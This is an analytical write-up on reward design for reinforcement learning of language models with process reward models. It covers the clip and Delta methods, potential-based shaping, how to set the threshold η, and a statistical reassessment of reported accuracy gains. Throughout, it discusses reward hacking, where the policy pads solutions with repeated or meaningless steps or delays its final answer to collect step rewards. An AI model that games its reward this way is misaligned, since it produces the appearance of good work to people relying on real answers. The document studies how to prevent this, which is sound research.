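Clip-Delta also fixes a weakness in Delta that doesn't show up in the return of the whole solution. Suppose the policy has finished its reasoning and can either write the final answer or first repeat a correct step that scores 0.9. If the answer is right, the return from the final-answer step is 5, because the last step gets no process reward, while the return from the repeat is 5.9. The repeat lowers the reward of the step before it by 0.9, so the return of the whole solution stays the same. But the policy has already written that earlier step, so repeating has the higher return at the moment of choice, and the policy faces the same choice again after the repeat.

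With Clip-Delta, the repeat and the final answer both have a return of 5, and a nonsense step that scores 0.15 has a return of 4.65, so there is no longer an incentive to delay the ending. Gao and colleagues found that training with Delta alone was stable, so the incentive may have little effect in practice. The policy gradient they print with their proof also credits the last step with its own score. That would remove most of the incentive, but it doesn't match their definition of Delta, which gives the last step zero. Anyone trying to reproduce their method should follow the definition and monitor the number of steps.

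### How Delta differs from potential-based reward shaping

Delta resembles an older technique, a certain kind of extra reward that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 never changes which policy is best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on their paper, gives an example of extra reward that went wrong. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward again on each lap. Padding a solution with repeated steps is much the same failure.

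The remedy is to assign every state a number, called its potential and written Φ, and to reward each move by the change in potential:

F = γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor, which is 1 when there is no discounting. Without discounting, riding away from the goal loses as much reward as riding towards it earns, so riding in a full circle earns nothing. When a language model solves a problem, the state is the solution prefix and a move is the next step.

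*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) analyzes this for episodes that end after finitely many moves. The potentials in between cancel, as the scores do in Delta. Without discounting, the extra reward over the whole episode is the potential of the end state minus that of the starting state. No action affects the starting state, but actions can affect which end state is reached, so the end state's potential can favor a worse ending. In the paper's example, one ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Their undiscounted shaped rewards are 1,000 and 110, so the worse ending gets the higher shaped reward. Setting the potential of every end state to zero solves this.

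*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives the same condition for finite episodes and notes that the guarantee still holds if the potential changes during training. The condition matters for language models because every finished solution is a different end state. If the PRM's score were the potential and the final score stayed in the sum, training would favour the finished solutions that the PRM scored highest.

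If the end potential is zero and there is no discounting, shaping changes the return from step k by −Φ(prefix before step k). Every candidate for step k starts from the same prefix, so their returns all change by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

Delta breaks this by assigning each reward one step early. If the potential is minus the PRM's score, moving from prefix k to prefix k + 1 gives a reward of xₖ − xₖ₊₁, which is exactly the Delta reward. But that move is step k + 1, and Delta assigns the reward to step k, so the return from step k contains xₖ, which depends on how the policy writes step k.

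The PRM can therefore change which step has the higher expected return. Suppose one candidate step leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and scores 0.9, while another does so 70% of the time and scores 0.2. With a weight of 1 on the PRM score and 5 on correctness, the expected return under Delta is 3.9 for the first step and 3.7 for the second, even though the second leads to a correct answer more often. Potential-based shaping would keep the second step ahead. At these weights, a score gap of 0.7 can outweigh a difference of up to 14 percentage points in success rate.

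Correcting this departure from the guarantee would defeat the purpose of Delta. In *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*, Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019) analysed look-ahead advice, in which the potential depends on the action as well as the state. Delta is a case of this scheme. They found that the action's own potential stays in the return and biases the policy gradient, the direction in which training changes the policy. Adding a term can cancel this bias, but for an algorithm that learns from full returns, training then becomes identical to training without the advice. In Delta, the PRM's scores therefore influence the policy only through the departure from the guarantee, and whether that helps depends on how good the scores are.

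Reversing the difference to reward a step for raising the score doesn't work when rewards are summed. If the last score drops out, the process return from step k becomes minus the score of step k − 1, which contains no information about step k.

Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, reward the rise in potential, but they add it directly to a segment's advantage without summing the later rises, so nothing cancels. Their potential is the fraction of short trial completions that reach the right answer, not a PRM score. They criticize an earlier method for comparing the final outcome only with the potential before each segment, because it doesn't penalize a segment that makes success less likely. They also make γ smaller for longer segments, deliberately giving up the exact guarantee so that training favors concise solutions.

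The clip isn't a difference of potentials, so it has no guarantee of this kind. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) draws the same conclusion about its own generated rewards. It warns that a bonus for every step can favour longer solutions, and that even a one-time bonus, which can't accumulate, can change which solutions training prefers. Delta's process return for a whole solution is just the score of the first step, so it can have the same effect as a one-time bonus.

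Even rewards in the correct form can lose the guarantee in practice. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, uses a true potential difference as its process reward. But it applies that reward to whole groups of responses with GRPO's normalisation, and its potential only approximates the value of a state. *TACO* therefore presents the theorem as an argument that the design is sound and claims no guarantee for the full training procedure.

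### Results on the synthetic probes

Gao and colleagues computed the clipped and Delta returns for the same padded solutions that had shown the problem with raw scores. Both methods kept the return from growing without limit when a solution ended in nonsense steps or repeated a middle step. The clipped return also fell further as the repetition grew longer.

Algebraically, the process return of a whole solution under Delta depends only on the score of the first step. Neither kind of padding changes that step, so its score and the return stay the same. If a Delta probe shows any difference on a solution with at least two steps, that points to an error in the code.

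With the clip, steps added at the end can't raise the return, but whether they lower it depends on the PRM. The return falls only if some of them score below η, as nonsense steps such as "Step ready." do at any reasonable threshold. Repeats that keep scoring 0.9 would leave the return unchanged. Running the probe on one's own PRM is therefore still useful with the clip, because it shows whether repetition lowers the return or has no effect on it.

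Returns for whole solutions also don't show Delta's incentive to delay the ending. To measure it, one can take a correct solution just before its final step and compare the return from writing that step immediately with the return from repeating an earlier step first. Under Delta, the second return is higher by α times the score of the repetition. Under Clip-Delta, it should never be higher.

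## How to choose the threshold

Gao and colleagues write only that a "suitable" threshold gives most steps a reward of zero and penalises low-scoring steps. They don't give the value they used or compare alternatives, and no released code or later use of the clip appears to supply a value. They also trained a separate PRM for each base model, so a single value may not have suited all their runs. Anyone using the clip therefore has to set the threshold, η, from the scores of their own PRM.

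### What goes wrong at either end

At η = 0, every process reward is zero because no score is below zero, so training uses only the success reward. At η = 1, the cap never takes effect, and each step's process reward is its score minus 1. Useful thresholds lie between these values.

The padded solution that Gao and colleagues printed shows both errors. Five of its steps contain no mistakes and score between 0.93 and 0.98, while three meaningless steps score 0.12, 0.13 and 0.20. The total penalty for each group depends on η as follows:

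| η | Penalty on the five error-free steps | Penalty on the three meaningless steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 2.40 |
| 1.00 | 0.22 | 2.55 |

At a threshold of 0.10, meaningless steps get a process reward of zero, which neither encourages nor discourages padding. At 0.95, the ordinary steps that score 0.94 and 0.93 lose 0.01 and 0.02, so the policy can increase its reward by writing fewer steps. The total penalty of 0.03 is small next to the 5 points for a correct answer, but it can still matter in GRPO. If every solution in a group is correct, only the penalties differ, and dividing by the group's standard deviation turns even tiny differences into full-sized advantages.

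Any threshold from just above 0.20 up to 0.93 separates the two groups, but the threshold also determines how much reward the low-scoring steps lose. A step that scores 0.15 loses 0.15 at η = 0.3 and 0.75 at η = 0.9. To raise the threshold without making the penalties larger, one has to lower the weight α as well.

When in doubt, a low threshold is safer. If η is too low, training falls back towards answer checking alone, which already improved the small model's accuracy. If η is too high, the clip also penalizes sound steps, which adds a pressure unrelated to correctness. If ten sound steps each score 0.05 below η, the first step's return drops by 0.5 with the clip alone, but only by 0.05 with Clip-Delta. This advice follows from the formulas, not from an experiment.

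### Thresholds from related work

The closest published values come from methods that use a threshold to judge whether a step is correct. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) gives 0.5 as the usual threshold, and the first step that scores below it counts as the first error. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) chose 0.8 using ProcessBench. They use the threshold in reinforcement learning only to find the first error in a wrong solution, so that training can reward the correct steps before it.

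*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each of several models, using the value that gives the highest F1 score on the grade-school problems in ProcessBench. This F1 score combines accuracy on solutions that contain an error with accuracy on solutions that don't.

These values are reasonable starting points, but the clip uses a threshold differently from a classifier. With a threshold of 0.5, a classifier makes the same error whether a sound step scores 0.49 or 0.01, while the clip deducts 0.01 in the first case and 0.49 in the second. F1 also weights both kinds of error equally, but with the clip, penalising a sound step is probably worse than missing a wrong one.

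The rule that most steps should get zero can also mislead when many solutions are wrong. In 3,000 wrong solutions from training, Liu and colleagues found that an average of only 34% of the steps came before the first error. Suppose a policy fails on three quarters of its problems, as Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct did on MATH before training. If its solutions are similar in length and the PRM gives low scores from the first error onwards, about half of all steps should get a penalty. Lowering η until a clear majority got zero would then remove the penalty from steps that the PRM had correctly scored as poor. The rule makes more sense when applied only to correct solutions.

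### How sensitive training is to a fixed offset

The closest measurement of this sensitivity comes from recommender systems. *ProRL* (Hou, Mei and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write a path of recommendations that gradually leads a user from familiar items to a chosen target. The total reward was a sum of step rewards that were positive on average, and the policy soon wrote nearly identical paths of the maximum length, ten items, much as a language model pads its solutions.

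They tested a correction that subtracts a fixed constant from every step reward after dividing the rewards by their standard deviation. They tried constants of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 on a dataset of Amazon books and tracked path length over the first ten epochs. With a constant near 0, paths still grew to about ten items. At 0.8 they shrank to about one item, and at 1.0 to almost none. At 0.6 the length swung from epoch to epoch without settling.

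Hou and colleagues recommend measuring the constant instead of guessing it. Their method, called centring, averages the step rewards over the paths from the first training epoch, keeps this average fixed, and subtracts it from every step reward. An extra step then adds no reward on average, and path length settled at three to four items.

Centring the rewards didn't control path length by itself, though. Another experiment, on film ratings, kept the centred rewards and changed only how training computed advantages. Paths still grew to ten items with GRPO's group baseline, but shrank to 1.5 with a basic method that credits every step with the whole path's reward.

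These results apply only partly to the clip. Hou and colleagues subtracted a constant without a cap, so the average step reward could be positive or negative depending on the constant. Clipped rewards are never positive, so even a very low η can't bring back the overlong outputs in the same way. Training could still collapse towards short outputs, but the success reward works against this because a solution that stops too early usually gets the wrong answer. Hou and colleagues' runs with a fixed constant had no separate success reward. Training may therefore be less sensitive to η than it was to their constant, but Gao and colleagues didn't measure this.

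Estimating the constant from early samples is worth adopting, but a low percentile of the scores of error-free steps suits the clip better than the average, because it leaves nearly all of those steps at zero. The five error-free steps in the table average 0.956, so setting η to that value would penalize the steps scored 0.94 and 0.93.

### How PRM errors shift the right threshold

Failed completions lower the label of a correct step, as *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* also notes, so PRMs trained on such labels probably give sound steps lower scores on hard problems. The size of the effect is easy to estimate for the labels that Gao and colleagues used, which need only one success in 8 completions:

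- On an easy problem, the completer might succeed from a sound prefix 30% of the time. The chance of a "correct" label is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%.
- On a hard problem, it might succeed 5% of the time. The chance is then 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%.

A PRM that learned these labels perfectly would score the two prefixes 0.94 and 0.34, although neither contains an error. With η = 0.5, the second would receive a penalty of 0.16. A wrong step from which the completer recovers 10% of the time would score 0.57 and receive no penalty. Any threshold high enough to penalize the wrong step would also penalize the correct step that scored 0.34.

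Gao and colleagues trained their PRM only on questions that Qwen2-7B-Instruct answered at least once correctly and at least once incorrectly in 16 attempts. This excludes questions the model never solved, but a question it solves 5% of the time has a 56% chance of being included. They don't report scores by difficulty, so the effect on their PRM is inferred from how they made the labels.

The wording of a step can also shift its score. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) lengthened steps without changing their content, by repeating text within the step or having a language model reword it at greater length. Their PRM gave the longer versions higher scores. Tiwari and colleagues, using other PRMs, found that scores fell slightly when they lengthened the wording of solutions, so the effect seems to vary between models.

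Under the clip, extra words can raise a step's reward only by reducing its penalty, so a higher η increases the number of steps where extra words can help. This is again an inference, because Zheng and colleagues used their PRMs to choose among finished solutions and not to train a policy.

They correct the bias with a penalty on the number of tokens and a second model, trained together with the PRM, that estimates how much of the score comes from length. When the PRM picked the best of 16 solutions written by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the full method raised average accuracy on two benchmarks from 57.9% to 61.5%. The chosen solutions were also about 40% shorter, but half of the candidates were artificially lengthened versions, which probably exaggerates this drop. The best correction strength was 1.1 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 0.7 for MetaMath-Mistral-7B. Such a correction changes the scores,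 so it should be applied before setting η.

PRMs' tendency to overrate wrong steps also matters when choosing the threshold. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 69.3% of wrong steps and rejected 4.3% of correct ones on PRMBench. Label imbalance probably contributes to this tendency, and it is large in PRM800K, where 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are.

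The paper's remedy, PRISM, trains the PRM on pairs of steps that continue the same prefix, one correct and one wrong. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ is the correct step's score, r⁻ is the wrong step's score, and σ is the logistic function. Some of the steps labeled wrong come from later in the same solution, so they may be true but premature. PRISM lowered the share of wrong steps accepted to 47.1% but raised the share of correct steps rejected to 12.7%.

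This trade is less clearly worthwhile for the clip than for other uses of a PRM. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* argues that accepting wrong steps is worse than rejecting correct ones, because it steers the policy towards wrong steps, while rejecting correct steps mainly slows exploration. Under the clip, a wrong step that passes the threshold gets zero, the same as a correct step that passes, so the PRM doesn't discourage it but doesn't reward it either. A correct step below the threshold loses reward. If η is set to the test's cutoff, switching to PRISM would roughly triple the share of correct steps that lose reward.

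A lower η could compensate for this. Across a range of cutoffs, PRISM had a better trade-off between the two errors than the original PRM, so it may still work better with the clip. In the paper's GRPO runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 42.5% on GSM8K with PRISM and 31.2% with the original PRM, but these runs didn't test the clip.

Retraining a PRM with a loss that depends only on the difference between two scores makes the old threshold η unreliable. The loss stays the same if both scores rise or fall by the same amount, so two PRMs can rank steps equally well and still need different values of η.

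### A procedure for setting η

The procedure recommended below is based on these measurements and the formula, but it has not been tested in a full training run.

1. Sample a few hundred solutions from the policy before training. Group the problems by how often the policy solves them, for example in 16 attempts.
2. Have people or a strong language model find the first error in each solution. Steps before it are sound, including those in solutions that end up wrong, and the first error itself is a wrong step. Leave out later steps, whose correctness is ambiguous.
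3. Add padded steps to some correct solutions, both meaningless ones and repeats of correct steps.
4. Score everything with the PRM and plot the scores of sound, wrong, meaningless and repeated steps separately for each level of difficulty.
5. Put η in the gap below nearly all sound steps and above most wrong and meaningless ones. If the scores overlap, start at the 5th percentile of the sound steps on the hardest problems.
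6. Count the sound steps that score below η, and work out the average penalty for a correct solution at each level of difficulty.

The labels in the second step need to come from a source other than the PRM, because the PRM would appear to make no mistakes if judged against its own labels. A correct final answer doesn't show that each step is sound, because a solution can reach the right answer despite a wrong step.

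The last step matters because η can be too high for hard problems even when the overall share of penalised steps looks acceptable. For example, suppose correct solutions have ten steps. If 5% of the sound steps on easy problems fall short of η by an average of 0.1, the average penalty per solution is 10 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.05. If 40% of the sound steps on hard problems fall short by an average of 0.2, the penalty is 0.8, about a sixth of the reward for a correct answer at the weights Gao and colleagues used.

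Repeated steps shouldn't influence the choice of threshold, because a value high enough to catch them also penalises sound steps. If wrong steps also score as high as sound ones, the problem is the PRM, and no threshold will separate them. If compute allows, short training runs at two or three values around the chosen η, plus one with only the success reward, will show whether the choice matters.

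The right threshold can also change during training. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a run in which the process reward on validation data kept rising while the success rate peaked and then fell. One possible cause it lists is that the policy moves too far from the solutions the PRM was trained on. The procedure is therefore worth repeating on a smaller sample every few hundred updates, and sooner if the share of steps below η changes sharply. A drop in that share can mean that the policy makes fewer mistakes or that it has found wrong steps that the PRM overrates, and new labels are needed to tell which.

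Recalculating η from the latest scores at every update would be risky. If the policy's steps got worse, their scores would fall and lower the threshold, so the penalties would shrink just when they were needed. Hou and colleagues froze their average to avoid a similar drift. It is safer to change η only at a checkpoint, after looking at labelled steps. With PPO, the value function then needs time to adjust, because the same solution now has a different return.

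## What the clip did to accuracy

Gao and colleagues published one experiment that tests the clip by itself. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO for five epochs, at the same weights of 1 and 5 as before, and changed only the reward added to the success reward. They measured accuracy on the MATH test set with greedy decoding and with sampling at temperature 1. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so it gives one fixed answer per problem. Sampling at that temperature draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

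The last two columns give the difference from training with the success reward only, in percentage points.

| Reward | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampling accuracy (%) | Greedy difference | Sampling difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90 | 16.79 | −5.68 | −10.26 |
| Success reward only | 30.58 | 27.05 | – | – |
| With raw step scores, epoch 1 | 11.16 | 14.68 | −19.42 | −12.37 |
| With normalised scores, epoch 2 | 29.66 | 27.14 | −0.92 | +0.09 |
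| With normalised scores, epoch 5 | 12.36 | 12.84 | −18.22 | −14.21 |
| With Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 | −0.28 | +1.35 |
| With Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 | +0.10 | +0.91 |
| With Clip-Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 | +0.86 | +1.15 |

The clip clearly prevented the collapse that raw step scores caused. It is much less certain that it improved on the success reward alone.

### Preventing the collapse

Greedy accuracy was 19.14 percentage points higher after five epochs with the clip than after one epoch with raw scores, a difference of 957 of the 5,000 test problems. The gap is more than twenty times its standard error. This comparison understates the clip's advantage, because accuracy with raw scores fell further in later epochs.

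A gap this large can't come from the choice of test problems, but it could come from one unlucky training run. *Stop Summation* makes that unlikely, because its runs with summed step scores also failed. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with step scores alone, and again with a success reward on a tenth of the problems. Both runs collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 their average score on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped to about 30, from 39.5 before training.

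The PRM in *Stop Summation* could give wrong steps negative scores, so those runs also help show why the clip needs to cap positive scores. Summing the scores made the policy more likely to write planning or reflection steps, which scored well, and less likely to write the steps that solve the problem. Penalizing poor steps did not prevent this while good-looking steps still earned a positive reward.

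Gao and colleagues also tried normalising the scores, as GRPO does. Normalising has the same weakness, because any step that scores above average still earns a positive reward. Accuracy held for two epochs, dropped sharply from the third and ended at 12.36%. The drop fits the argument for capping rewards at zero, but they report only this run's accuracy and don't describe its solutions.

The normalised run also shows that short trials can mislead. At epoch 2, it was less than a point behind the finished success-only run on greedy accuracy and slightly ahead on sampling accuracy, so a trial stopped there would have made normalising look safe. Clip, Delta and Clip-Delta all stayed stable for five epochs, but Gao and colleagues didn't train for longer.

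### Comparing the clip with the success reward alone

On greedy accuracy, the model trained with the clip solved 1,515 problems and the model trained with the success reward alone solved 1,529. The difference of 14 problems is well within sampling error. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n problems is

√(p · (1 − p) / n)

which is about 0.65 points for p = 0.3 and n = 5,000. For the difference between two independent measurements it is about 0.92 points, more than three times the observed 0.28.

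The true error is probably smaller, because both models answered the same problems and only those that one solved and the other missed affect the difference. If the models disagreed in this way on 750 problems, the standard error would be √750 / 5,000, or 0.55 points, and the clip's deficit would still be well within the noise. Clip-Delta's gain of 0.86 points with greedy decoding, or 43 problems, would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the two models disagreed on fewer than about 480 problems. Gao and colleagues don't report the number of disagreements.

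The clip's sampling gain of 1.35 points is stronger evidence. With one sampled answer per problem, the standard error would be about 0.9 points, so the gain could easily be chance. But Gao and colleagues probably averaged several answers per problem. With one answer to each of 5,000 problems, accuracy would have to be a multiple of 0.02, and the reported 27.05 isn't. They had 16 answers per problem available, since they also report Pass@16, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts. If they averaged all 16, randomness in the sampled answers adds only about 0.2 points to the standard error of the difference.

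None of these calculations include variation between training runs. Reinforcement learning trains on randomly sampled solutions, so repeating a run with a different random seed produces a different model. Gao and colleagues report no repeated runs, seeds or error bars. Their experiment on batch size gives a rough idea of how much accuracy can move for reasons unrelated to the PRM. They trained the same model with only the success reward and arranged 8,192 solutions per batch in three ways:

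| Questions per batch | Solutions per question | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampling accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 1 | 30.12 | 25.82 |
| 2,048 | 4 | 30.66 | 26.63 |
| 1,024 | 8 | 30.58 | 27.05 |

Sampling accuracy varied by 1.23 points, almost as much as the 1.35 points gained with the clip. This spread likely overstates the noise, because sampling accuracy rises steadily down the table, and some of that rise is probably a real benefit of having more solutions per question. Still, a gain this small between two single runs isn't enough to show that the clip helps.

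*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, another study that used PRMs, trained each combination of policy and reward three times. For one combination that used both PRM scores and answer checking, one of the three runs failed before its first checkpoint, so the reported result averages the other two. A single run of that combination could have either succeeded or failed.

### Why sampling accuracy may have gained more

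The clip narrowed the gap between greedy and sampling accuracy. The gap was 8.1 points before training, 3.5 with the success reward alone, 1.9 with the clip, 2.7 with Delta and 3.2 with Clip-Delta.

A plausible explanation is that penalties for poor steps make a model's occasional bad choices rarer without changing its most likely answer. Greedy decoding never makes those choices, so its accuracy would stay about the same, while sampling accuracy would rise. But any change that concentrates probability on the model's most likely tokens would have a similar effect, even one unrelated to step quality. Sampling from the success-only model at a lower temperature, which also concentrates probability, could test whether it catches up, but Gao and colleagues report sampling only at temperature 1.

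Whether the clip justifies the compute needed to run a PRM depends partly on how the model will generate answers. In the only direct test, the clip didn't improve accuracy with greedy decoding. The sampling gain would matter more to someone who plans to draw many answers at temperature 1 and take a majority vote, though Gao and colleagues didn't measure accuracy with voting.

### Clip-Delta on six models

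Gao and colleagues tested Clip alone on only one model. They then trained six models with Clip-Delta, which had the highest greedy accuracy in the first experiment, and compared each with a run using only the success reward. The table shows accuracy on MATH, with the success-only result before the arrow and the Clip-Delta result after it.

| Model (all "Instruct" versions) | Greedy (%) | Difference | Sampling (%) | Difference |
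|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 30.58 → 31.44 | +0.86 | 27.05 → 28.20 | +1.15 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 70.26 → 70.94 | +0.68 | 66.29 → 68.13 | +1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.34 → 76.78 | +0.44 | 74.22 → 74.63 | +0.41 |
| Qwen2-7B | 60.14 → 60.54 | +0.40 | 56.39 → 58.17 | +1.78 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 76.42 → 76.00 | −0.42 | 73.12 → 74.09 | +0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.16 → 83.38 | +0.22 | 79.95 → 81.22 | +1.27 |

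The first row repeats the scores from the earlier experiment, so it isn't a second test of that model.

These differences come from subtracting the accuracy scores. The paper instead reports each method's gain over the untrained model, and it misstates the success reward's greedy gain on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct as 4.68 points, when the accuracy scores differ by 5.68. Subtracting the reported gains would therefore put Clip-Delta's advantage over the success reward at 1.86 points instead of the correct 0.86.

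Sampling accuracy rose in all six pairs of runs, by 1.24 points on average. This average is more informative than the result from a single pair, because each pair includes its own run-to-run variation. Treating the models as independent trials gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 1.8 points. The average difference in greedy accuracy is 0.36 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.8, so the true difference may be zero. Both intervals understate the uncertainty, because all six models belong to the same family, were trained with the same recipe and were evaluated on the same test.

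Gao and colleagues also introduced a selection effect by choosing Clip-Delta partly for its result on the first model. Without that model, the average greedy difference falls to 0.26 points, but the sampling difference hardly changes, at 1.25. The sampling gain from Clip-Delta on MATH is therefore their paper's best-supported improvement over the success reward.

On GSM8K, greedy accuracy rose more than sampling accuracy, by an average of 0.71 points compared with 0.38, which reverses the pattern on MATH. The individual greedy differences ranged from −0.08 to +1.44 points. GSM8K has only 1,319 test problems, so even the largest difference amounts to 19 problems. If Clip-Delta mainly removes occasional bad choices, sampling accuracy should have gained more here too, though neither measure had much room to rise because the models already solve around 90% of the problems.

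Clip-Delta hardly changed Pass@16 on MATH. The score was the same on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, fell by 0.18 points on Qwen2-7B-Instruct and rose by 0.12 to 0.44 points on the other four models. Gao and colleagues write that Clip-Delta improved every model on every metric except greedy accuracy on Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, but their table also shows the tie and the fall in Pass@16. Clip-Delta seems mostly to have made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve within 16 attempts, rather than able to solve new ones.

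The paper's main results table makes the method look more effective than it is, because it compares Clip-Delta with the models before any reinforcement learning. The right baseline for judging what the PRM adds is the run trained with the success reward alone. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's sampling accuracy on MATH rose by 28.46 points, but the success reward alone accounts for 27.19 of them. Gao and colleagues also note that this model tended to produce strange characters when sampled, which lowered its starting score.

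All these results date from 2024 and come from models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues list the lack of larger models as a limitation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had already gone through reinforcement learning before they trained it, and its greedy accuracy barely changed with either reward.

### Later tests and citations

No later paper appears to have trained a model with the clip or compared another method with it. The comparisons in later work on PRMs use other baselines:

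- *Beyond Correctness* (2025) compares its method with GRPO and with a blend of the success reward and the average step score.
- *PRPO* (2026) uses GRPO, a similar average and the method from *Stop Summation*.
- *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests four alternatives, including one that adds a reward for each step and one that subtracts the group's average, but none that caps step scores at zero.

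These papers therefore can't show whether their methods do better or worse than clipping. But their baselines suggest that averaging step scores became more common than clipping them.

The nearest later experiment is in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It learns a reward for each step by training a second model to tell the policy's solutions from expert ones, and updates that model throughout training. On GSM8K, it trained Llama-3.2-3B with six different limits on the step rewards:

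| Range of allowed rewards | Accuracy (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 54 | 52–56 |
| −1 to 1 | 57 | 55–59 |
| −3 to 3 | 54 | 52–56 |
| −5 to 5 | 58 | 56–60 |
| −10 to 10 | 52 | 51–54 |
| No limit | 58 | 56–60 |

The paper concludes that clipping is a secondary design choice in its setup. That conclusion is weak evidence about clipping scores to zero or below, because every range in the table allows positive rewards, and the range from 0 to 2 allows no penalties. The reward model also kept learning, so the policy had less opportunity to exploit a fixed flaw in it. With a frozen PRM, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, removing the limit on rewards is much riskier.

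The table is more useful as a sign of how noisy such comparisons are. Accuracy is 58% with a limit of 5, 52% with a limit of 10, and 58% with no limit. It is hard to explain why only the limit of 10 would lower accuracy. Variation between training runs is a more likely cause, and if so, the printed intervals don't capture it. Differences of a percentage point or less between single runs, like most of those in Gao and colleagues' tables, need even more caution.

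In their survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) cite Gao and colleagues' paper for the problem of meaningless repetition. They did not repeat the experiment, so their citation is not evidence that the clip works. They also warn that reported gains from reward design are hard to interpret and even harder to reproduce, because the training algorithm, the data and the sampling procedure can all affect the result.

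The compute needed for a proper replication depends on which effect is being tested. Gao and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter runs each took about 8 hours on 32 H100 processors, or 256 processor-hours. If accuracy varies between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which is a guess, three runs with the clip and three without would give a standard error of about 0.4 points for the difference. That is small enough to detect a 1.35-point gain in accuracy with sampling, and the six runs would take about 1,500 processor-hours. Detecting a 0.28-point difference with greedy decoding would take about 26 runs of each kind and more than 13,000 processor-hours, which is hard to justify for an effect that small.

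## Why clipped step scores favour shorter solutions and how to test for it

With the clip, a step can lose reward but can't earn any, so a solution with fewer steps has fewer chances to lose reward. This wouldn't matter if the PRM gave low scores only to bad steps, but some sound steps get them too. Suppose a sound step scores below the threshold with probability p and then loses d on average. A solution made of K sound steps loses, on average,

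K · p · d

If p = 0.1 and d = 0.3, with the weights of 1 and 5 that Gao and colleagues used, a ten-step solution loses 0.30 and a four-step solution loses 0.12. The difference of 0.18 equals the reward from 3.6 percentage points of accuracy, since 0.18 / 5 = 0.036. Training would therefore favour the four-step method even if it gave the right answer up to 3.6 points less often. Each extra step has to raise the chance of a correct answer by 0.6 points to offset the 0.03 it loses.

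The pressure toward shorter solutions is stronger on hard problems. In the example used for setting the threshold, 40% of the sound steps on such problems scored below the threshold, by 0.2 on average. Each step therefore lowers the reward by an average of 0.08, which is equivalent to 1.6 points of accuracy. The four-step method could then be up to 9.6 points less accurate and still earn a higher reward. This is unfortunate because hard problems tend to need the most steps.

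The penalties can make a full attempt score worse than a guess. At the same rates, a ten-step attempt loses 0.8 in penalties. If the policy solves 10% of such problems, an attempt earns 0.5 for correctness on average, for a total of −0.3, while a one-line guess that passes the threshold gets 0. With η = 0.5, ten correct steps that all score 0 lose 5 points, which cancels the whole success reward and leaves a perfect solution with the same total as an empty answer. No usable PRM should score that badly, but ordinary errors are enough to produce the 10% example.

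If no sound step scores below η, the bias among correct solutions disappears, because they all get the full success reward whatever their length. In wrong solutions, each low-scoring step after the first error still lowers the reward. This penalty is useful if those steps are padding, but it also discourages attempts to find and repair the error.

### Why a baseline leaves the bias in place

Training algorithms subtract a baseline from the return, but a baseline for the whole response doesn't remove the bias. Suppose a group contains two correct solutions, one with four steps and a total of 4.88, the other with ten steps and a total of 4.70. The group average is 4.79, so the advantages are +0.09 for the shorter solution and −0.09 for the longer one. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, also 0.09, and the advantages become +1 and −1. PPO's value function doesn't remove the bias either.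 It predicts one return for the current point in the text, whether the policy goes on to write two more steps or eight, so subtracting the prediction doesn't change the difference in return between the two continuations.

A baseline for each step would remove the length bias on average, but it would again reward padding, as happens when GRPO normalises clipped rewards step by step. Similarly, any fixed correction per step that is large enough to cancel the average penalty on sound steps also gives a positive reward to every step above the threshold. As long as the PRM penalises some sound steps, a constant can remove either the length bias or the reward for padding, but not both.

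A similar problem occurs in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studied methods that reward the agent when a second model can't distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. Some formulas for this reward are always positive, which encourages the agent to prolong an episode, while others are always negative, which encourages it to end the episode early. Raw step scores correspond to the positive formulas and clipped scores to the negative ones. When Hou and colleagues subtracted too large a constant from each step reward, their recommendation paths also shrank to about one item.

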